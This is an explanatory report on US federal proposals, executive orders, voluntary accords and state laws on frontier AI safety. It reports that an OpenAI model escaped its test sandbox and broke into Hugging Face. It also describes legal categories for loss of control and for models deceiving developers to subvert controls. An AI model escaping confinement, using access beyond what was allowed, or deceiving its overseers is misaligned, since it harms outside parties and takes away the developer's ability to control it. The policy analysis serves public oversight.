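# Rules for advanced AI in the United States: safety, accountability and fairness requirements proposed for national law

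## What is being regulated, and which national proposals are on the table?

The United States has no federal statute that sets safety rules for the companies building the most capable AI models. Members of Congress spent much of 2026 trying to write one, and by early December they had at least eight plans in circulation. Some would require little more than published safety procedures and outside checks, while one would ban a whole class of AI. California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier safety laws, so large developers must already follow safety rules in some states.

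### AGI and frontier models

Public debate about advanced AI often focuses on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do the full range of human cognitive work. There is no agreed test for AGI, so two competent people can disagree about whether a current model qualifies. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A court would have trouble applying that definition because it doesn't specify which work counts, which humans to compare against, or who decides.

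Most US bills regulate "frontier models" and avoid the term "advanced AI". Frontier models are general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time, and the bills usually identify them by the amount of computation used to train them. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill from July, is typical. It defines a "foundation model" as one trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to many different tasks. A foundation model counts as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) arithmetic operations. A company that has trained such a model, or has started to, is a "frontier developer".

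This is a blunt way to draw the line, but it has practical advantages. A developer knows roughly how much computing a training run will need before it starts, so it can tell in advance whether the law applies. An official can check the figure against records of chips and running time. That matters for any law with penalties attached, because courts can refuse to enforce a statute so vague that people cannot tell what it demands. (The obvious weakness is that computation only stands in for capability, and a cheaper training method could yield a dangerous model below the line.)

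The harms that worry legislators also do not depend on whether a model counts as AGI. In July 2026 an OpenAI model called GPT 5.6 Sol escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment where OpenAI was testing it, and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*, from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, gives that break-in as a reason for legislating.

One proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, does rest on a looser concept of this kind. It concerns superintelligence, usually understood as AI that surpasses people at nearly all cognitive work. To make that idea enforceable, its sponsors partly relied on a list of "precursor" traits that would also bring a system under the ban. The magazine Reason, in *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), objected that the resulting ban covers models already in use. A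 computing threshold mostly avoids such disputes over which models are covered.

### Safety, accountability and fairness

People use these three words loosely, and the proposals make more sense with narrower meanings.

Safety here means preventing severe harm. The FRONTIER Act targets "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. These include a model helping with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Bad tax advice from a chatbot may be unlawful, but it is not a safety problem in this sense.

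Accountability requires someone to explain what a system does and what precautions surround it, someone else to be able to check that explanation, and someone to fix the fault, pay for the damage or face a penalty if things go wrong. A company that publishes a careful safety plan meets only the first requirement if no outsider can test the plan and nothing happens when the company ignores it. Rep. Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, had this gap in mind when she said that "no industry gets to police itself" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

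Fairness means that AI does not lead to unjust treatment of people or groups. The company at issue is often a deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system on others, such as an employer screening job applicants or a bank deciding on loans. A different firm may have developed the system, which may be far too small to count as a frontier model.

So progress on one aim need not bring progress on another. A model that reliably refuses to help with weapons can still rank women's applications below men's. A hiring tool can be fully documented and audited every year and still reject applicants unfairly. This is one reason the bills on frontier models barely address fairness, which appears mostly in separate legislation, above all the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of Rep. Yvette Clarke and Sen. Edward Markey, both Democrats.

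### Statutes, rules, orders and promises

The government can set requirements for AI developers in several ways, which differ considerably in force and in how long they last.

A statute is the strongest kind of national rule. Both chambers of Congress must pass the same text, and the president must sign it or two-thirds of each chamber must vote to override a veto. A statute can bind private companies directly and carry penalties that courts enforce. Only another statute can repeal it, although a court can strike it down if it violates the Constitution. A president elected in 2028 who disliked a statute passed in 2027 could limit its effect by enforcing it weakly, but could not cancel it.

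Congress often writes the main duty into a statute and leaves the details to a federal agency, which then issues a rule. The FRONTIER Act would give this job to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) lists three sets of rules that this official would have to issue within 180 days, including rules on the minimum contents of a developer's safety plan. The official would have to publish a draft, take public comments and consider them before issuing the final version. A final rule binds companies much as a statute does, and to withdraw it, the agency ordinarily has to repeat the procedure and give reasons that will survive a lawsuit. Rules are still easier to change than statutes, which is useful in a fast-moving field but also allows a new administration to weaken them.

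An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. It can direct the Commerce Department to test models, but it cannot force a company to hand one over unless Congress has already passed a law giving the president that power. Officials who want to act against a developer therefore have to find an existing statute that fits. Lieu's office complains that the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" to shut down two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, whose hacking abilities had alarmed the department. Lieu was promoting his own bill and had reason to stress the awkwardness, but the legal point is sound. A later president can also revoke an executive order, as Donald Trump did with Joe Biden's main order on AI in January 2025, on his first day back in office.

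Then there are voluntary agreements, in which a company promises to do something, such as giving government testers early access to a model. These are quick to arrange and need no vote in Congress. Seven leading AI companies made promises of this sort to the White House in July 2023. A company can usually walk away from such a promise without penalty. (There is a partial exception, since the Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that deceives consumers, and a false public statement about safety might qualify.)

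### The main proposals

Before comparing proposals, it helps to know how far each has advanced. A discussion draft or an outline has no legal standing; its sponsors circulate it to attract comments. A text becomes a bill when a member of Congress introduces it, and it then receives a number starting with H.R. in the House or S. in the Senate. The leadership refers the bill to one or more committees, where most bills stay. A committee that wants to advance a bill holds a "markup", a meeting to amend the text and vote on it. The full chamber may then take up the bill.

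| Proposal | Sponsors | Date | Central idea | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Sens. Josh Hawley (R-MO) and Richard Blumenthal (D-CT) | 29 September 2025 | The Department of Energy evaluates advanced AI before release | Introduced in the Senate; not enacted |
| Great American AI Act | Reps. Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA) | 4 June 2026 | A broad national framework that would suspend some state laws for three years | Discussion draft; never numbered |
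| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Obernolte, Trahan and four other representatives | 23 July 2026 | Safety plans, incident reports and outside assessment, with heavier duties for larger developers | Referred to two House committees; not enacted |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Reps. Ted Lieu (D-CA) and Nathaniel Moran (R-TX) | 23 July 2026 | Developers must be able to shut a model down, and the government can order them to | Introduced in the House; not enacted |
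| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sen. Bernie Sanders (I-VT) and Rep. Greg Casar (D-TX) | September 2026 | A ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced development | Introduced; not enacted |
| Senate talks | Sens. Ted Cruz (R-TX), Amy Klobuchar (D-MN) and John Thune (R-SD) | September 2026 | A duty to guard against catastrophe, and a government power to block unsafe models | Negotiation; no public text as of mid-September |
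| Trahan's revisions | Trahan | 19 November 2026 | Changes to the FRONTIER Act | Proposed; not part of the bill as introduced |
| SAFE AI Act | Reps. Sara Jacobs (D-CA), Celeste Maloy (R-UT) and Don Beyer (D-VA) | 19 November 2026 | Federal safety requirements that leave states free to add more | Outline; bill text still to come |

Three of the entries come from the same series of drafts. Obernolte and Trahan began with the U.S. House of Representatives' 269-page *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Its most disputed part was preemption, the displacement of state law. The draft would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of a model but not those on its use, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

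Seven weeks later the two sponsors introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) presents it as part of the larger framework, with six sponsors, three from each party. The bill won over some critics of the June draft. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, praised the narrower preemption and the auditing provisions in a Trahan press release reproduced by Capitol Releases. Praise is to be expected in a sponsor's press release, but Purser also wanted further improvements, and Rep. Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, one of the six sponsors, called the bill "not perfect" in the joint announcement. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), a legislative tracking record, shows that the bill was referred to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space,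 and Technology Committee on the day it was introduced, with no further action as of early September.

Lieu and Moran introduced their bill on the same day. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (Roll Call, 2026). Two weeks later, Lieu called for its passage before the end of 2026 in *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

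The Senate proposal is harder to describe, because the negotiators had published no text by mid-September and most of the reported detail came from unnamed sources. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) recounts that Semafor's sources attributed the effort largely to the resignation of a researcher at Anthropic. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bill as early as the following week. The terms in the table come from a Reuters report, summarised on 14 September in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which cited two Senate aides, a lobbyist and one other person close to the talks. The extent of the government's power was still under discussion. The senators gave less detail in public. Cruz wrote on X that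 he was working with Klobuchar and Thune on catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats, and Klobuchar said in a statement that any agreement must make developers work with government experts to verify and test models (Stan, 2026). On 15 September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described consensus as elusive and President Trump as opposed to regulation. By 16 September, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) judged the chance of action before the November elections essentially gone. Anything attributed to "the Senate bill" is best read as describing terms still under negotiation at the time of the report.

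Other bills matter to particular parts of the subject. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), which the law firm updated in June, includes these:

- The AI LEAD Act (S. 2937), from Hawley and Sen. Richard Durbin (D-IL), would make developers and deployers liable for harm that their systems cause.
- The RISE Act (S. 2081), from Sen. Cynthia Lummis (R-WY), would do nearly the reverse and shield some developers from civil liability if they meet set conditions.
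- The AI Whistleblower Protection Act (H.R. 3460 and S. 1792), from Obernolte and Sen. Chuck Grassley (R-IA), would protect employees who report security weaknesses or violations.
- The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act (H.R. 6356 and S. 3308), from Clarke (D-NY) and Markey (D-MA), would protect people from bias and discrimination by algorithms and let them sue.

Steptoe marked all four only as "introduced". The only enacted law in its selection was the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, which concerns sexual images published without the subject's consent. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor as of mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

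### What January 2027 changes

The current (119th) Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then lapses, regardless of its sponsors or committee progress. Members of the 120th Congress can reintroduce the same text, but it will get a new number and start over in committee. If they lapse, H.R. 9925 and S. 2938 will be useful mainly as drafts. The SAFE AI Act has the least progress to lose, since its sponsors were still collecting comments on an outline in late November.

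Democrats will hold the majority in both chambers, so they will control the floor schedule and choose the committee chairs, who largely decide which bills get a hearing and a markup. In the Senate, Thune will no longer be majority leader and Cruz will no longer chair the Commerce Committee, so two of the three negotiators will lose the positions that gave their talks much of their influence.

Interest in the subject is growing. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91 percent of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI. It also reports on a new House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, two of whose three founders, Beyer and Moran, are named on proposals in the table. Sen. Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, wants a joint committee of both chambers modelled on the one Congress created for atomic energy in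 1946. Not everyone expects much to come of this. Rep. Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican who is leaving Congress, raised a familiar but serious objection on X, arguing that AI companies fund the politicians who would have to regulate them.

Democrats also cannot legislate alone. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster, which the new majority will not have without Republicans, and Trump keeps his veto until January 2029. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, sees the veto as an opening for light regulation. Londono writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that would favour light regulation under any Congress, but is right about the votes. A bill the president vetoes would need two-thirds of both chambers to become law, and the proposals in the table with Republican sponsors are more likely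 to reach that number.

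## What does the federal government already do about advanced AI?

The federal government publishes guidance on managing AI risk, tests some of the most capable models before their release, and has persuaded six large companies to promise outside audits. Nearly all of this depends on the companies' consent. There have been two main exceptions. President Biden ordered developers in 2023 to report large training runs, a duty that ended when President Trump revoked the order in 2025, and the Commerce Department turned export law against two Anthropic models in June 2026. (A December 2025 order aimed at state AI laws and the rules for agencies' own use of AI put no safety duties on developers.)

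### The NIST framework

The oldest of these instruments is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. Congress had told NIST, a Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards and guidance, to produce a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI. The framework divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage.

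Suppose a hospital wants to buy a system that decides which patients a nurse should see first. Governing means settling who is responsible for the system, what policies they follow and who can overrule it. Mapping means identifying whom the system affects and how it could hurt them, perhaps by missing symptoms that rarely appear in the records it learned from. Measuring means testing for those failures before and after the hospital starts using the system. Managing means deciding how to respond to the results, such as by fixing the system, restricting it or not buying it. NIST treats governing as part of the other three, since testing achieves little if nobody has the authority to act on the results.

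The framework is voluntary because Congress asked for a voluntary one and gave NIST no power to enforce it. It also sets no limit on acceptable risk, so a company could work through every step, decide to accept a serious danger, and release the model. Guidance like this gains force mainly when a law refers to it. Under Texas's AI statute, for example, substantial compliance with NIST's guidance for generative AI can help a company defend itself.

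NIST's AI Risk Management Framework covers fairness as well as safety, and lists controlling harmful bias as a characteristic of a trustworthy system. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for NIST to remove the framework's references to diversity, equity and inclusion.

### Executive Order 14110, 2023 to 2025

In October 2023, Biden made reporting compulsory. He relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents certain powers over industry for national defence. The White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) directed the Commerce Department to require information from any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The company had to describe its training plans and how it protected them from intruders. It had to report who held the model's weights (the numbers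 that make up a trained model, which anyone with a copy can run) and how they were guarding them. It also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find dangerous behaviour.

The order defined these models by what they could do, such as making it much easier for a non-expert to build a biological weapon. Until the Commerce Department worked out technical criteria, the order used a threshold of 10^26 operations in training, the same one the FRONTIER Act now uses. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

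Developers had to report the tests they ran on risks such as bioweapons, hacking and self-replication, but the order's reporting provisions did not require them to hold back a model that did badly. A separate part of the order, based on emergency economic powers, directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models.

Trump revoked the order within hours of taking office in January 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release*. The reporting duty lapsed with it. The Commerce Department had run a pilot survey and, in September 2024, proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but it never issued a final rule, which would have been harder to undo.

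### CAISI and its testing agreements

The revocation did less damage to voluntary arrangements. Biden's Commerce Department set up an AI Safety Institute inside NIST, and the Trump administration kept it under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The institute announced testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the new administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

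The agreements with those three further companies date from 5 May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says they cover research and evaluations before deployment. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) notes that CAISI can also assess a model after release, and that developers may supply versions with their safeguards reduced or removed. CAISI concentrates on dangers to national security, such as hacking and help with biological or chemical weapons, and a public model will usually refuse to help with these. Testers learn little from those refusals about what the model could do for someone who found a way around them, so access to versions with weaker safeguards is important.

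CAISI cannot compel any of this, because NIST is not a regulator and no statute requires developers to give CAISI their models. It can test open-weight models without permission because anyone may download the weights, and in 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek on that basis. To test a closed model before its release, CAISI needs the developer's cooperation.

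### Executive Order 14409, step by step

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, and the Trump administration began to reconsider its hands-off approach. Trump declined to sign a draft order in May but signed a revised one, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave officials 60 days to set up a scheme for reviewing new models.

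The scheme starts with a classified benchmark, a set of tests that measure how well a model can hack. Officials from the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had to develop it, consulting NIST and others, and choose a score above which a model needs special attention. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, then decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), considers this significant because it gives an intelligence agency the lead role in judging commercial AI.

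The score is classified, so a developer cannot work out in advance whether its model qualifies, as it could with a computing threshold. It can ask the government about a model under development, and officials may share their assessments "as appropriate". The benchmark also measures only cyber capability. A model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at designing pathogens would not qualify under the order, although CAISI could still examine it through an agreement.

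A developer with a covered model can then give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". That release may happen well before the public launch, although news reports often describe the period as a month before public release. The government helps choose the partners, and their early access is meant to let organizations such as electricity companies and banks find and repair weaknesses in their own systems before criminals get hold of a similar model. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that offered three days would comply with the order. The order contains no procedure for what happens if the testers find something alarming.

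The last step is a disclaimer that nothing in the order's section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A writer at Just Security, a legal forum, points out that the president could not lawfully have created such a requirement without a statute behind it, and the order invokes none. The disclaimer applies only to what that section authorises and does not affect any powers the government has under other laws.

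The leaked May draft differed from the signed order mainly in its longer access period of 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats the two texts as otherwise nearly identical. Trump therefore accepted most of a text he had rejected weeks earlier, with a shorter wait for companies.

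### From the order to the August framework

Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, but in practice the public lost access too. The government later let the models return after working with Anthropic to strengthen their security. It is doubtful that export law extends this far, and an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog discusses the difficulties.

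The government then asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, and on 26 June the company released it only to a small group of trusted partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" in a public post. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July. These dates come from *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a sharply critical account by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, but the quotations from OpenAI and Altman support this part of it.

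The voluntary framework the order called for was ready on time. A White House official confirmed on 3 August that it was final but did not describe its contents, CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day, officials went through it with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies, Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. The White House did not plan to publish it and would share the details only with participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

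Outsiders therefore know about the text mostly from leaks. The fullest account is Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), which relies on several unnamed people who were briefed by participants in the meetings or knew of the discussions. According to Axios, the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". This sounds broader than the order's test of hacking ability, though the classified benchmark may make the definition more precise. During the review, the model is kept in a high-security environment, where only some employees can access it and detailed logs record who does. Officials from several parts of the administration take part, and they have encouraged companies to submit versions close to the one they intend to release. This makes sense because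 further training could make an early test out of date.

The framework excludes open models and explicitly does not restrict them once they are public. This is a large gap if the concern is hacking, because nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reported a day later that officials were considering closing this gap.

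*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a policy director at the Foundation for American Innovation filed a freedom-of-information request for the framework, and that a coalition from left and right asked for the text in September. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unknown, including which models it covers. Secrecy harms the public, and a company that has not seen the terms can hardly decide whether to accept them.

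### The September accord and its deadlines

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed a further set of promises called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Each company agreed to put internal controls on its models, bring in an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and have a board committee review the findings. The controls are supposed to track a model's capabilities and its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend.

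Trump called the White House's safety accord with major AI developers "morally binding", but it has no enforcement mechanism, as Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Microsoft has a testing agreement with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) but has not signed the accord.

The September text had no dates either. The companies agreed on some in early December, after meeting a White House task force that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, gives the schedule:

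| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team that watches over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt basic in-house standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Convene an independent committee of the board to check compliance (an aim, not a firm promise) |

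These dates make the promises easier to check, because outsiders can ask in January whether a company has hired its auditor. They are much less help in judging the quality of the audit. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, and the standards due in January are the companies' own.

### Should the rules stay voluntary?

The administration's first argument is about innovation. Order 14409 opens by crediting American leadership in AI to the industry's talent and the government's refusal to burden it with regulation. Vice President JD Vance had made a similar argument in Paris in 2025, saying that the future of AI would be won "by building" rather than by worrying about safety.

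Speed is a stronger argument. Officials produced the August framework in two months, while Congress worked on rival plans for most of the year and passed none. House Speaker Mike Johnson said technical progress had already made the recommendations of an earlier House task force obsolete. That is a fair reason not to write test procedures into a statute, but a weaker objection to a statute that leaves those details to an agency, as the FRONTIER Act would.

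Outsiders also need a developer's help to test a frontier model properly. Trump told reporters that the models are so complex that it is very hard for an outsider to examine them. A company that trusts the testers may give them a version without safeguards and explain its odd behavior, but it may leave the matter to its lawyers if it expects a fine. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, notes that companies already give CAISI early access and that extending the practice would need no new law. It also fears that a compulsory checkpoint would eventually become a political weapon.

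One objection to voluntary access is that the developer chooses whether to take part, which version to submit and for how long, and can release the model whatever the testers conclude. The companies most willing to cooperate may also be the ones that need the least oversight. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued after the September accord that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Anthropic signed the accord, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the way to address AI's "very real risks" was "still under discussion", according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

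OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face happened during the company's own testing, which a government review timed to a model's release may never cover. According to Duball's summary, the New York Times later reported that staff had raised security concerns months earlier and that the company had ignored them. A voluntary scheme depends on the judgement of the same executives who set the release dates. The accord's internal controls and auditors address that weakness, but the accord does not penalise a company that neglects them.

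Some critics make nearly the opposite complaint, that the government's scheme is voluntary only in name. The Center for American Progress argues that the action against Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer, and that Trump now runs a licensing system without authority from Congress. On the right, the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank friendly to the technology industry, largely agrees. Its *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the order an involuntary licensing regime in practice and cites the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6.

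The evidence for this is good but incomplete. OpenAI delayed a broad launch because officials asked it to, two weeks after they had forced a competitor's models off the market. Nobody has shown that OpenAI agreed out of fear, and a company might reasonably hold back a model with strong hacking abilities anyway. But the June episode weakens the James Madison Institute's case, because the checkpoint it warned about appeared without a statute, and so without a published standard for companies to meet. *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, calls the result the worst kind of licensing because the decision was arbitrary and came after customers were already relying on the model.

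A statute could restrain the government as well as AI companies. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model. It wants Congress to grant that power for limited periods, with mandatory disclosure and a right to challenge the decision in court. The September accord says "it may make sense to codify" its steps over time, though Trump still opposes federal legislation.

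## What do California, New York and Illinois require of frontier developers?

All three states require large frontier developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, to summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and to report serious incidents. Illinois will also require them to hire an outside auditor every year. None of the three laws sets a minimum level of safety that a model must meet before its release. California's law has been in force since 1 January 2026, and the other two take effect on 1 January 2027.

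Federal drafters worked from these state laws. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk, for instance, follows California's almost word for word. The bill would also displace much of what the states have enacted, and a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names all three laws as examples of its targets.

### How SB 1047 became SB 53

State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, wrote two frontier safety bills. The first, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties and similarly grave harms. It would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm and required them to be able to shut a model down completely. The version the California Legislature passed in 2024 would also have required an outside firm to audit them every year.

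Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of whether anyone was using the system in a high-risk setting (Governor of California, 2024). His objection explains little about the later SB 53, which also covers models based on their size, regardless of where people use them. SB 53 differs from the vetoed bill much more in the duties it imposes than in the models it covers.

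After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and they published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. The report outlined an approach that supporters call "trust but verify". Companies have most of the technical expertise, so they design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, and the government checks their claims.

Wiener's second bill, SB 53, was meant to put that advice into law. An analysis for the California State Assembly called it "light-touch" and narrower than SB 1047, and noted that it set no particular standards for the companies' plans. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

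California's final law no longer contains the duty of reasonable care or the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* points out that it also lacks the "kill switch" and third-party audits of earlier proposals. The normal deadline for reporting an incident grew from 72 hours to 15 days. In the findings at the start of the law, the legislature still remarks that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but nobody can sue a company for disregarding a finding.

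### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has two tiers. The lower tier covers every frontier developer, using the same computing threshold as the FRONTIER Act. Computing used for later fine-tuning counts towards that threshold. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the serious duties apply only to large frontier developers.

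A developer's main duty is to write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework that addresses ten topics listed in the law. The framework must describe how the developer decides that a capability has become dangerous, what precautions it then applies, and how it reviews those precautions before releasing a model. It must also cover the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of using the developer's models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. Another topic is the use of third parties to assess risks, which is all that remains of the compulsory audit. The wording seems to let a developer comply by disclosing that it makes little use of outside testers.

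Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. A smaller company's report needs only basic facts, such as the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It can include this information in the "system card" that many companies already publish with a new model. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe and justify the redactions where it safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

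Developers give some information only to the state. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. These reports are exempt from California's public records law.

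"Critical safety incident" has a narrow definition that covers four cases. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if someone dies or is hurt as a result. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. So does a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

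No deaths or injuries were reported when OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face, as described earlier. SB 53 therefore probably required OpenAI to report the break-in only if the model had deceived OpenAI in the way the last category describes. This means a model can escape a sandbox and hack another business without triggering the main reporting duty in the country's first frontier safety law.

California's whistleblower protection for frontier developers covers employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Others, such as an engineer outside the safety team who notices something alarming, have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. A frontier developer may not punish covered employees for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a violation or a serious catastrophic danger, or use a contract to stop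 them from doing so. An employee can sue, and if they show that speaking up contributed to their dismissal, for example, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it.

Under California's SB 53, only the Attorney General can seek penalties for breaches of the disclosure and reporting duties, up to $1 million per violation. The penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller developer that ignores its reporting duties breaks the law but faces no fine under it.

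### What New York and Illinois changed

New York's legislature passed a tougher bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after agreeing changes with the legislature, but objected in a memorandum that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and they bring the law into line with California's. The text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeals the original article and replaces it with a new one.

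New York added a regulator, a new office in the Department of Financial Services with power to make rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The office could make the duties more detailed without going back to the legislature. Large developers in New York and Illinois must also keep their state filings on ownership and business up to date (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*).

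Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, after it passed both chambers almost unanimously. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) gives this date. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives 7 July, but CBS News' *Pritzker signs new Illinois law creating accountability for artificial intelligence developers* says he signed it on a Monday, and 6 July was a Monday.

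| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | December 2025; amendments 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
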